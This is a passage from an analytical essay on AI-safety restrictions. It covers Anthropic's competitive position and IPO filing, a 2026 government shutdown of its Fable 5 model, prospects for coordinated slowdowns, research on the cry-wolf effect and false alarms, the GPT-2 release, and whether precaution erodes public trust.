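A company can still bear the burden of restricting its AI alone. Anthropic says it introduced its ASL-3 protections "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023, and that some companies have since added filters against biological weapons. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He is not a neutral judge of his own company's influence, but the frameworks do exist. Their adoption doesn't show that anyone would follow a company that stopped training, which is a far greater sacrifice than adding a filter.

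Whether the world becomes less safe when one developer stops alone also depends on how much danger the competition itself creates. Suppose a careful developer would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if it took the lead, and a careless one would have a 3% chance. If both continue and each is equally likely to lead, the overall risk is 2%. If the careful one stops, the risk rises to 3%, consistent with Anthropic's argument. But suppose the race makes both cut corners and doubles their risks to 2% and 6%. The overall risk is then 4% while they compete. If the careful developer stops, the careless one no longer has to hurry, and the risk falls to 3%.

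Nobody knows which of these examples is closer to the truth. Amodei accepts part of what the second example assumes, that a company in the lead accelerates the whole field. The argument is also convenient for any company that believes it is more careful than its rivals, as most companies probably do.

The argument that restricting AI helps competitors is much weaker against slowing down than against stopping. A company that is six months ahead can spend two extra months on safety and still be four months ahead. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If that is true, the company has managed to show at least some restraint and stay at the front.

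### What Anthropic told investors

In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 to list its shares on the stock market, Anthropic warns that the regulation it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". It also says that regulators have used its disclosures, and could do so again, as grounds for stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face. Lansing (2026) quotes both passages in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*. A company that looks for dangers in its models and publishes what it finds may therefore attract restrictions that a rival avoids by investigating less, which could discourage other companies from looking.

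In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow development of its most capable models only if the whole industry does, which fits the February policy. On his reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it can't use AI to improve AI, which makes slowing that work while rivals continue look very damaging to the company.

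Anthropic also described the June order as something that could happen again. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company warned in an earlier copy of its prospectus that such measures could cause "significant reputational harm". The company's warning about "material revenue losses" concerned a different dispute, which began in February when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. Stanciuc's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors it could face enforcement that rivals in a similar position might escape. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings aren't evidence that customers left.

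The February dispute led one large customer, the Pentagon, to switch suppliers. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). By mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). If the new suppliers accept the uses Anthropic refused, the refusal lost Anthropic a customer and prevented little. But the Pentagon was following a presidential order, so its departure is weak evidence of how an ordinary business would react to a filter or a delay.

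### Foreign reactions to the June shutdown

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alarmed politicians in countries that rely on American AI. In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* quotes a milder response from Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who thought nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be making a mistake if it didn't diversify.

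Europe's push for independence had started before the shutdown. Nine days earlier, on June 3, 2026, the European Commission published plans for European chips, cloud computing and AI. One aim was to triple the European Union's data center capacity within five to seven years. But the Commission had not confirmed how to finance the estimated €422 billion of investment, and one economist who campaigns for European technology called the package "very feeble". Europeans who wanted to leave American AI also had no equal European substitute. Models from Mistral, the French company that many politicians named as the alternative, lagged behind the American ones.

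Some responses went beyond speeches. Tom's Hardware reports that France cited the shutdown when it announced it would replace Palantir, an American data company, with a domestic supplier. Alex Stamos, a security executive, said American companies were rushing to sign backup contracts for foreign open-weight models. However, Stamos had organized the open letter against the order, and a backup contract may never lead to much use. Austria's state secretary for digitalization instead urged EU countries to explore bringing Anthropic to Europe.

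In the United States, critics worried more about China. After the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, David Sacks, who had publicly argued the government's side in its dispute with Anthropic, recalled Trump's earlier strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," he wrote, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, called it "a gift to China" to ban Fable while selling China the chips to develop its own version, according to Politis. He was objecting partly to the chip sales, which the government could restrict without keeping any American model from its customers.

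### Did customers leave?

Axios also reported that use of Chinese open-weight models had surged in the preceding weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and that Chinese models held several of the top places in its usage ranking. But Axios linked the surge to customers' efforts to cut costs. OpenRouter's users can also switch models unusually easily, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of large companies with long contracts. Showing that the order caused a shift would require comparing Anthropic's customers with similar customers of a company that kept its models online.

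Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier and clearly had not left in large numbers.

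Revenue growth did slow, though, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the dollar increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Fable 5 was offline from the evening of June 12 until July 1, so nearly all of the interruption fell in the second quarter, when growth was faster. The shutdown could have reduced third-quarter sales only through a lasting loss of trust.

Mowshowitz offers other explanations: customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, OpenAI's were impressive, and demand may dip in summer. He also mentions Fable 5's data retention, which is partly a safety measure. If it drove customers away, Anthropic did lose business because of a precaution, but one other than the shutdown. The third-quarter operating loss had little to do with customers leaving. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power under expensive short-term contracts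 and $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

The revenue lost in the shutdown was also small compared with Anthropic's resources. The company took in an average of about $127 million a day in the second quarter, so losing every sale for 18 days would have cost it about $2.3 billion. The actual loss must have been far lower, because its other models stayed on sale and Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, so even a $2.3 billion loss would not have forced it to train fewer models.

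The order may still have done damage. Anthropic might have grown faster without it, and losses among foreign customers can be missed in company-wide totals. Some of the damage would also take longer to appear. A government that decided in June to build its own AI would not have a competitive model by September, and a hospital choosing a supplier for ten years may now count the risk of another shutdown against American companies.

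### China's shortage of computing power

A short restriction can make a country lose its lead only if a rival is close enough to take it. Developers need enormous numbers of chips to train and run the best models. Nolan cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China together hold about 90% of the world's computing power for AI. By this measure, China is the only serious rival to the United States. The estimate doesn't give each country's share, but China seems to be short of chips. Khan objected to selling China more chips, arguing that it needs them to build its own version of Fable.

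Chinese developers have a shortage of chips that is hard to overcome in the 18 days an American model was offline, or in the 13 days between GPT-5.6's limited and full releases. Both models already existed, and neither delay gave Chinese developers more chips. A halt to American training for a year or more would be different, because it could give Chinese companies time to catch up using the chips they had.

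China's shortage of chips protects the American lead in development better than it protects American sales. A Chinese company needs its own chips to train an open-weight model, but customers can then run the model on their own, including in American data centers. Open-weight models can therefore take customers from American companies, and give attackers a substitute for restricted American models, even while China is short of chips. They also can't be withdrawn if a danger is discovered later. An American restriction that pushes users towards them may leave developers and governments with less control than before.

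### Would it help if everyone slowed down?

If all the leading developers accept the same restriction, none of them loses customers to the others. Several have moved towards this idea. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). In July over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research (AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*).

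In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed Amodei's call to slow down, but policymakers were divided.

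Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by early December OpenAI also wanted to slow AI progress. Any shared limit on progress would need a way to measure it, but Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, told Axios that AI companies could try to game the benchmarks that regulation relies on. If a benchmark missed a dangerous ability, a developer could build a dangerous system without exceeding the limit, while a harmless model with a high score would set off a false alarm.

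Even with a good measure, developers would have to agree on when a model had reached a limit. Anthropic could not always decide whether its own models had reached one, even with full access to them and no rival disputing its judgment. Companies with billions of dollars at stake would presumably find it even harder to agree.

Companies would also need to know that their rivals were complying. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the huge computing infrastructure behind these models complicates any effort to monitor or enforce a slowdown. If every company promises to slow down only when it is confident that its rivals are doing so, none may ever start. Outside evaluators could help check compliance, which is a good reason for a company to admit them before there is a slowdown to enforce.

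Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In November he outlined legislation including speed limits on AI development. A law would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. Some smaller developers may suspect that the leaders want to preserve their lead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic called for the option of a pause only days after it had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

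A false alarm also does more harm to the public when every company adopts the restriction. If only one company withholds a model, its customers can often use another. Suppose a restriction by one company loses the public 1 unit of benefit and averts 10% of a possible loss of 100 units, because most attackers switch to a rival. A shared restriction loses the public 5 units, because customers can't switch, and averts 90%. The single-company restriction is worthwhile only if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 10%, while the shared one is worthwhile above about 5.6%. But if the danger isn't real, the shared restriction does five times as much harm.

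China is the hardest country to bring into any agreement. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips, so Chinese companies would have to accept limits while already at a disadvantage, and they may well refuse. American companies could still slow down together for a while without losing their lead, and how long depends partly on China's supply of chips. But they could not stop an attacker from using a Chinese open-weight model in the meantime.

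## Do warnings that do not come true cost the warner credibility?

Companies and governments will slow down together only if they believe warnings about dangers that none of them has seen. They may stop listening if enough warnings don't come true. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Studies of it disagree, and most of them are about bad weather. Accusations of crying wolf are common in the AI debate, but hardly anyone has measured whether people have stopped listening.

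### Electric shocks and tornado sirens

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms in laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with an electric shock and gave them warnings beforehand. In one version, the volunteers received three warnings and had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. False alarms affected both fear and protective behavior, and Breznitz tried to separate the two by putting people under time pressure. The distinction matters because someone can be less frightened by a second warning and still act on it.

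These volunteers knew that a person controlled the shock, so they could learn something about the experimenter from a canceled shock. Tornado warnings are different because no one controls whether a tornado appears. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

If false alarms make people ignore warnings, tornadoes should kill more people where false alarms are common. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, tested this with American records from 1986 to 2004. When the share of false alarms in an area was one standard deviation higher, a tornado there killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. They also found that earlier warnings prevented about as many casualties as false alarms caused, so forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms in exchange for earlier warnings.

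Nobody in that study observed whether people took shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer by asking people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. If the share of false alarms was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone had acted were about 18% lower.

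Oddly, the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. Nearly two-thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of the areas more than half of all warnings were false. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without keeping count. Or perhaps people in counties with many false alarms are less careful for some other reason.

In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) found that people who thought their tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that those who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter in a hypothetical tornado. An earlier version, which Ripberger and colleagues presented at a 2013 conference, used a survey of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. Both missed tornadoes and false alarms damaged trust, so a forecaster can't protect a reputation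 just by warning less.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) raises the strongest doubts about the cry-wolf effect. It reports four surveys of a total of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. On average, people guessed that 39% of their tornado warnings were false, when the true figure for their counties was about 87%. Neither the true share of false alarms nor the number of warnings predicted whether people had protected themselves, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have done so. 58% said a false alarm made them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, while 38% said they would second-guess it. The main feelings people reported after a false alarm were relief and gratitude.

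That is reassuring, but people may not do what they tell a survey they would. The link between perceived false alarms and action could also arise because people who go down to the basement every time have more reason to remember the tornadoes that never came. Almost a third of the respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been false, so Lim and colleagues had few places with accurate warnings for comparison.

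Research on automated alarms is also inconsistent. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites several studies in which operators responded more slowly or less often after frequent false alarms. But in the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people ignored both reliable and unreliable warnings. An earlier study found that false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to distrust the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

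This research makes it likely that false alarms moderately reduce a warner's credibility (the cry-wolf effect). It does not suggest that one false alarm, or even several, destroys that credibility.

### Telling people the probability

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the effect in a controlled experiment, described in full in LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014). Students played the manager of a road-salting company. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer advised the students over 60 nights. It recommended salting once the chance of frost reached 10% for some students, and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. Half of all the students also saw the probability of frost.

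The table shows how closely the 354 students in the final analysis followed the advice. A score of 1.00 means they made the same choices as students who received no advice.

| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Share of advice that was a false alarm | Compliance with advice alone | Compliance with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 1.11 | 1.20 |
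| 30% | 60% | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), students who received the most false alarms from a computer warning of freezing nights followed its advice less and made worse decisions. But reducing false alarms from 64% to 60% made no significant difference, and at 53% the students again complied less, perhaps because the computer now missed too many freezing nights. Showing students the probability of freezing helped more. With the warning threshold at 20%, it reduced the average expected cost from about $1,050 a night to $991, compared with a best possible $920. The paper therefore recommends changing how forecasters word warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn called false alarms a "subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most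 Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015). Probabilities seem to help with tornado warnings too. In two experiments described in PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people understood the danger better and trusted the warning more when it included probabilities.

An important exception comes from another of LeClerc's experiments, in which the students also had to decide whether to buy a special salt against a rare plunge to 0°F. The salt was worth buying if the chance of such a plunge was at least 17%. On a night when the chance was 24%, only 18% of the students who saw that figure bought the salt, compared with 74% of those who saw just the expected temperature. A third group was told that the odds of extreme cold were 9.5 times greater than on a typical winter night, and 91% of them bought it.

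People given an honest, low estimate of a risk may take fewer precautions than if they had been given no number. Comparing the risk with that on a normal day gets them to act, but it also leads some to act when they shouldn't. When the chance was only 10%, 41% of the third group, which was given this comparison, still bought the special salt.

### Dangers nobody has seen before

The cry-wolf effect could be stronger for AI than for weather. In tornado country, a tornado occasionally follows a warning, and people regain some respect for the warnings. People who warn of an unprecedented disaster have no earlier correct warnings to point to.

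In Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, the sirens meant to warn of a dam collapse have repeatedly gone off by mistake. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, one resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, which could be fatal if the dam broke. The mayor has driven to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. But these alarms were caused by faulty equipment, and people may be more forgiving when someone had a good reason to worry. Breznitz tested in experiments whether explaining the cause of a false alarm restores credibility, and UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that openness can reduce skepticism.

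Some false alarms appear to do little harm to the warner's credibility. In 1976 the authorities evacuated people from around La Soufrière, a volcano in the Caribbean, but the eruption they feared did not happen. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that later reviewers judged the evacuation justified, whereas failures to warn of deadly eruptions in Colombia, Japan and New Zealand drew lasting criticism. In research that LeClerc cites, most people who leave home unnecessarily for a hurricane say they would leave again.

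Some results from weather research can't be applied to AI. A forecaster can say that extreme cold is 9.5 times more likely than usual because there are a hundred years of temperature records, but there is no normal rate of AI catastrophes to compare with. The students in the salting experiment also received false alarms between 53% and 68% of the time, so we can learn little from their behavior about warnings that may be worth giving even if 99 in 100 prove false.

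The effect of lost credibility also depends on who must believe the warning. A safety classifier blocks a request whether or not the user believes in the danger. The people who must believe a warning about AI are mostly the executives, officials and legislators who decide whether to impose restrictions. They have more time to examine the evidence than a family listening to a siren, but they also have more reasons to find a warning inconvenient.

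### What a quiet decade should change

How much credibility should a warner lose? Suppose someone gives each of ten possible disasters a 5% chance, a skeptic gives each 0.5%, and none of them happens. If the disasters are independent, the probability of this outcome is

- 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the warner is right
- 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, if the skeptic is right

The evidence favors the skeptic by 95 to 60, or only about 1.6 to 1. A listener who initially thought the warner and the skeptic equally likely to be right should now give the skeptic a 61% chance of being right. The listener's estimate of the chance that the eleventh predicted disaster will happen falls from 2.75% to about 2.2%. If the threshold for action is 1%, the listener should still act.

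If another warner had said 50% each time, the probability that none of the ten disasters happened would be about one in a thousand, so the evidence would favor the skeptic by nearly 1,000 to 1. Nobody should rely on that person's next estimate. The two warners may have used equally alarming language, which is a good reason to ask for numbers.

The evidence would favor the skeptic over the 5% warner by 10 to 1 only after about fifty quiet outcomes. But if just one of the ten disasters had happened, the evidence would favor the warner by about 6.6 to 1.

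Quiet outcomes are even weaker evidence if people acted on the warnings, because precautions make disasters less likely whether the warner or the skeptic was right. Suppose precautions cut both estimates by four-fifths, the warner's to 1% and the skeptic's to 0.1%. Ten quiet outcomes would then favor the skeptic by just 1.1 to 1. The evidence is also weaker if the outcomes depend on one another. We may learn little more from ten models that are all too weak to help a poisoner than from one, and nothing about a much stronger model.

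Real listeners don't calculate like this, so whoever raises an alarm has to plan for how people actually respond. Suppose a warning averts 80% of a loss if everyone heeds it, but only 40% once half have stopped listening. If the loss is 100 times the cost of responding, the probability of loss that justifies acting doubles from 1.25% to 2.5%. This assumes the cost stays the same, as when a developer withholds a model and its rivals ignore the warning that prompted the decision. If the people who ignore a warning also avoid the cost of responding, the threshold hardly changes.

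A false alarm may also make people respond less to later warnings, which adds to its cost. Suppose responding to a warning costs C, a real disaster would cost 100C, and one false alarm weakens the response to the next ten warnings, so that each response averts two percentage points less of any loss. If each of those warnings has a one in twenty chance of being real, the expected extra loss is 10 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 100C, which equals C. That doubles the cost of the false alarm and raises the probability of disaster at which responding is worthwhile from 1% to about 2%. This is a reason to be choosier about warnings, but hardly one to stay silent until a danger is certain, and missing a real disaster would also damage credibility.

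### GPT-2

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019, is the case people most often call crying wolf. GPT-2 could continue almost any passage in fairly fluent English. OpenAI released a small version but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. In headlines, this became a claim that the AI was too dangerous to release.

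OpenAI was more tentative than the headlines. It said it wasn't sure the decision was right, called it an experiment, and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work. It did not predict a catastrophe or give a probability of harm.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. Also in August, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own model, the same size as the full GPT-2. OpenAI released the full version in November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In the intervening months, some outside researchers had found that readers often considered the model's writing credible, and others had found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

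The alarm about GPT-2 itself now looks false. Anyone has been able to download the full, unfiltered model for seven years, and no serious harm from it has come to light. The evidence of a false alarm is much stronger here than for Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent, whose makers have never released them unfiltered. It falls slightly short of proof because people who receive spam can rarely tell which model wrote it.

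The fear behind GPT-2's staged release was early but had some basis. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns using its far more capable later models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience from them. The staged release also did little harm, since it lasted nine months and GPT-2 had limited practical use. People who cite GPT-2 to show that AI developers exaggerate have a fair point about one model. But because OpenAI never said how likely it thought the harm was, nobody can work out how much credibility it should have lost.

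### Predictions, warnings and proposals

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. People who make this accusation often treat three different things as one.

A prediction fails when the event it names does not happen by the date it gives. Clear examples are hard to find. A public appeal on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false produced none that fitted. That is weak evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal and many of them were probably sympathetic to the warners. Critics do name people whose deadlines are still far off. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans could arrive in 5 to 20 years, and critics were accusing him of false alarms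 long before the first five years had passed.

A warning of an unlikely disaster is harder to judge. The public statement that many AI scientists and company leaders signed in May 2023, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, gave neither a date nor a probability. One year without a disaster can't refute it, but its signatories can't claim much credit for accuracy either. Warnings from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a halt, are also hard to test because he has repeatedly refused to say when he expects disaster. That refusal is honest if superhuman AI could arrive suddenly, but it also lets him say indefinitely that the disaster is still ahead.

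Critics often treat policy proposals as predictions, which they are not. In 2023 a nonprofit called The Future Society proposed audits and strict security for any model trained with more than 10²³ calculations, arguing that such models could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download. The nonprofit didn't predict that disaster would follow without the rules, so it hasn't been proved wrong. The proposal still looks like a misjudgment, and it probably made later proposals easier to dismiss.

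Proposals to restrict AI should still face some scrutiny, because anyone who makes one implies that the danger is likely enough to justify the restriction. Asking advocates how likely they think the danger is would let others judge them later.

Careful warners can also lose credibility when other people exaggerate. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* describes the coverage of 2023, when a Time magazine cover announced the end of humanity and another headline compared AI to the Terminator. A reader who concluded that disaster was a year or two off would have good reason to feel misled by now, even if no scientist had predicted that. The public may still listen to warnings, though. People have warned of nuclear war since the 1960s and of climate disaster since the 1990s, and many governments and voters still take both seriously although the worst has not happened.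 But people could see evidence of both dangers in the meantime, such as weapons tests and rising temperatures.

### Are companies' warnings a form of marketing?

A different accusation is that AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products to make them seem powerful. *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, a 2026 essay, argues that the company issuing a warning also controls the evidence, the timing and the interpretation, so the public can't tell science from branding and may eventually ignore a real danger. The essay does not claim that every warning is false.

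The usual reply to the claim that AI companies' warnings are marketing is that frightening people is a strange way to sell something. Thomas Edison tried to scare Americans away from alternating current in the 1880s, but that was his competitor's technology, and he called his own safe. AI companies' warnings have also cost them money. Anthropic told investors that regulation it supports could slow its growth, and it blocked nearly all biology questions when it launched Fable 5.

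This reply is only partly convincing. A warning that a model can outperform nearly every human hacker is also an impressive claim about a product that security companies may want to buy. The GPT-2 announcement brought OpenAI far more attention than an ordinary release would have.

A warning can be sincere and still be good for business, so the company's motives don't settle whether it is true. How much the warning should count as evidence depends on how likely the company would have been to issue it if there were no danger. Suppose the company would warn 90% of the time when a danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, because warnings attract attention. Its warning then multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5. If warnings hurt the company's business so much that it would issue a needless one only 10% of the time, a warning would multiply the odds by nine. A company that says its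 model is dangerous and restricts its own sales therefore deserves more belief than one that says so and sells the model to everybody.

Independent tests would help more than guesses about motives. The essay proposes a network of public laboratories that would check a company's claims within days and, if the first results were worrying, test more deeply over the following weeks. METR and the Commerce Department's testers have already examined recent models. But much of what they found is not public, as the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 showed, so outsiders still have to trust claims they cannot check.

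### Most people expected too little progress

AI has recently progressed faster than most groups of forecasters expected. This counts against the claim that people who warn about AI exaggerate what it can do, which those who call the warnings hype often assume. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

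Some of the errors were large. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that the best model would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, but the best score was 94% by September.

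These forecasts were about capability, not harm. Someone can be right that AI will soon solve hard mathematical problems but wrong that it will help terrorists. If anything, each large gain in capability that passes without a disaster counts slightly against anyone who expected one at that level.

Todd's results weaken one argument for ignoring warnings, that dangerous abilities are decades away. They also weaken the case for trusting superforecasters over AI experts on the risk of extinction, which the superforecasters rated much lower. If the superforecasters' estimate was low partly because they expected slow progress, they should probably raise it. The experts' estimate could still be wrong, since they could be good at judging how fast AI improves but bad at judging what people will do with it.

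### Keeping score

Katja Grace, who defends honest false alarms, thinks the fear of crying wolf is itself harmful. People who see a real but unlikely danger may keep quiet because they expect only one chance to warn others. She noticed this fear in herself. When people asked her whether the AI safety movement had raised false alarms about earlier GPT models, she was quick to say she knew of none, which implied that even one would have been shameful.

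Grace doesn't want to excuse every failed warning either, because then an alarmist could raise any number of them and never be wrong. She suggests collecting the predictions of people and movements and scoring the whole record. One common method takes the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages the results. Lower scores are better. For the ten possible disasters above, it gives:

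| Probability stated each time | Score if none of the ten happens | Score if one happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.00003 | 0.0990 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0925 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 50% does badly in both cases, so scoring quickly exposes people who exaggerate. Scoring is much worse at separating the 5% warner from the skeptic, because their scores are close whatever happens and a single event determines who ranks higher. For disasters that might occur once or never, no track record will be long enough to tell the two apart.

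Scorers could partly avoid this problem by asking about things that happen more often. A warner who thinks AI will soon help people make weapons should also have views on when models will pass particular laboratory tests, how long it will take someone to break a new filter, and how many serious attempts at misuse companies will report this year. Someone who does well on fifty such questions has earned some trust on the question nobody can score. That trust is limited, though, for the same reason that Todd's results provide little evidence about harm.

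A fair system would also have to score skeptics, who are hard to prove wrong because they rarely state a probability. And it would need to record how people responded to each warning, since a warning that leads to a successful restriction would otherwise count as a failed prediction.

Scoring requires warners to state probabilities, and the students who saw a 24% chance of extreme cold mostly did nothing. LeClerc's road-salting experiments suggest pairing the probability with a recommendation. Students did best when they received both, and the recommendation helped most when the probability was low but still high enough to justify salting. An AI developer could similarly say that it puts the chance of serious misuse at 3%, considers a filter worthwhile above 1%, and is therefore switching the filter on. If nothing happened, critics could dispute the 3% or the 1%, but could not say that the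 developer had predicted a disaster.

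## Does unnecessary precaution erode public trust?

Believing an AI company's warnings is different from trusting its products or the people involved, so a false alarm that damages a warner's credibility may leave other kinds of trust unchanged or even strengthen them. The closest evidence comes from 2021, when health authorities in Europe and the United States briefly paused the use of two COVID-19 vaccines. Most studies found that willingness to get vaccinated soon recovered, but people who already distrusted scientists or officials reacted much worse than others.

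### Trust in what, and in whom?

A restriction can affect trust in the technology, in the company that makes it, and in the authority that restricts it. After the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, one user might have concluded that the model was dangerous, that Anthropic had been careless, and that officials were paying attention. That user would trust the government more and the company less. Another user might have concluded that the model was fine and the officials had panicked, which would have the opposite effect. When a company restricts its own product, it is both the maker and the authority, so users have to decide whether it is being careful or hiding something.

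Losing trust is harmful only if the trust was deserved. A person who becomes warier of a dangerous model is better off. A false alarm does harm because people avoid something safe and may later ignore an authority that is usually right.

### Why a restriction can both frighten and reassure

*The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception* (Wiedemann and Schütz, 2005) sets out two opposite predictions. Precautions might make people feel safer by increasing their trust in those managing the risk, or less safe by suggesting that the danger is real.

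A regulator that often restricts harmless AI products can make people more afraid of the products it restricts and less afraid of the rest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 products are dangerous, and the regulator restricts 40 of those and 190 of the harmless ones. Anyone who knows this record should think a restricted product has a 17% chance of being dangerous, up from 5% before the regulator acted. For a product the regulator left alone, the chance falls to 1.3%.

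Both effects depend on the regulator being able to tell dangerous products from harmless ones. If it restricted products at random, people could learn nothing about a product's safety from whether it was restricted. So if people learn that many restrictions were unnecessary, they have reason to fear the restricted products less, but also to feel less confident about the unrestricted ones.

Few people know a regulator's record, so it takes experiments to find out how they respond to precautions. Wiedemann and Schütz ran two on "electrosmog", the electromagnetic fields from mobile phones and their masts. In the first, 246 people, mostly young and recruited at an Austrian university, read that an international commission considered the existing exposure limits adequate. Some also read about a precaution, such as Switzerland's decision to make its limits ten times stricter in certain areas. Those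 who did felt more threatened, though for one of the three precautions the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The precautions alarmed people more than being told that some scientists doubted the limits, which had no significant effect.

In the second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to involve residents in deciding where masts should go. Those who read about it had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health. Wiedemann and Schütz concede that the effects were small and needed confirmation.

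A much larger experiment mostly failed to confirm the earlier findings. Eggeling‐Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues (2026), in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities*, randomly assigned 2,169 adults in Germany and Greece to read basic information about mobile-phone radiation, the same information with tips for reducing exposure, or the information and tips with an explanation of what precaution means. The tips did not significantly change worry (an average of 3.31 out of 7 without them and 3.44 with them) or trust in the authorities (4.44 and 4.42). They did make people rate phones as more dangerous for anyone who takes no precautions.

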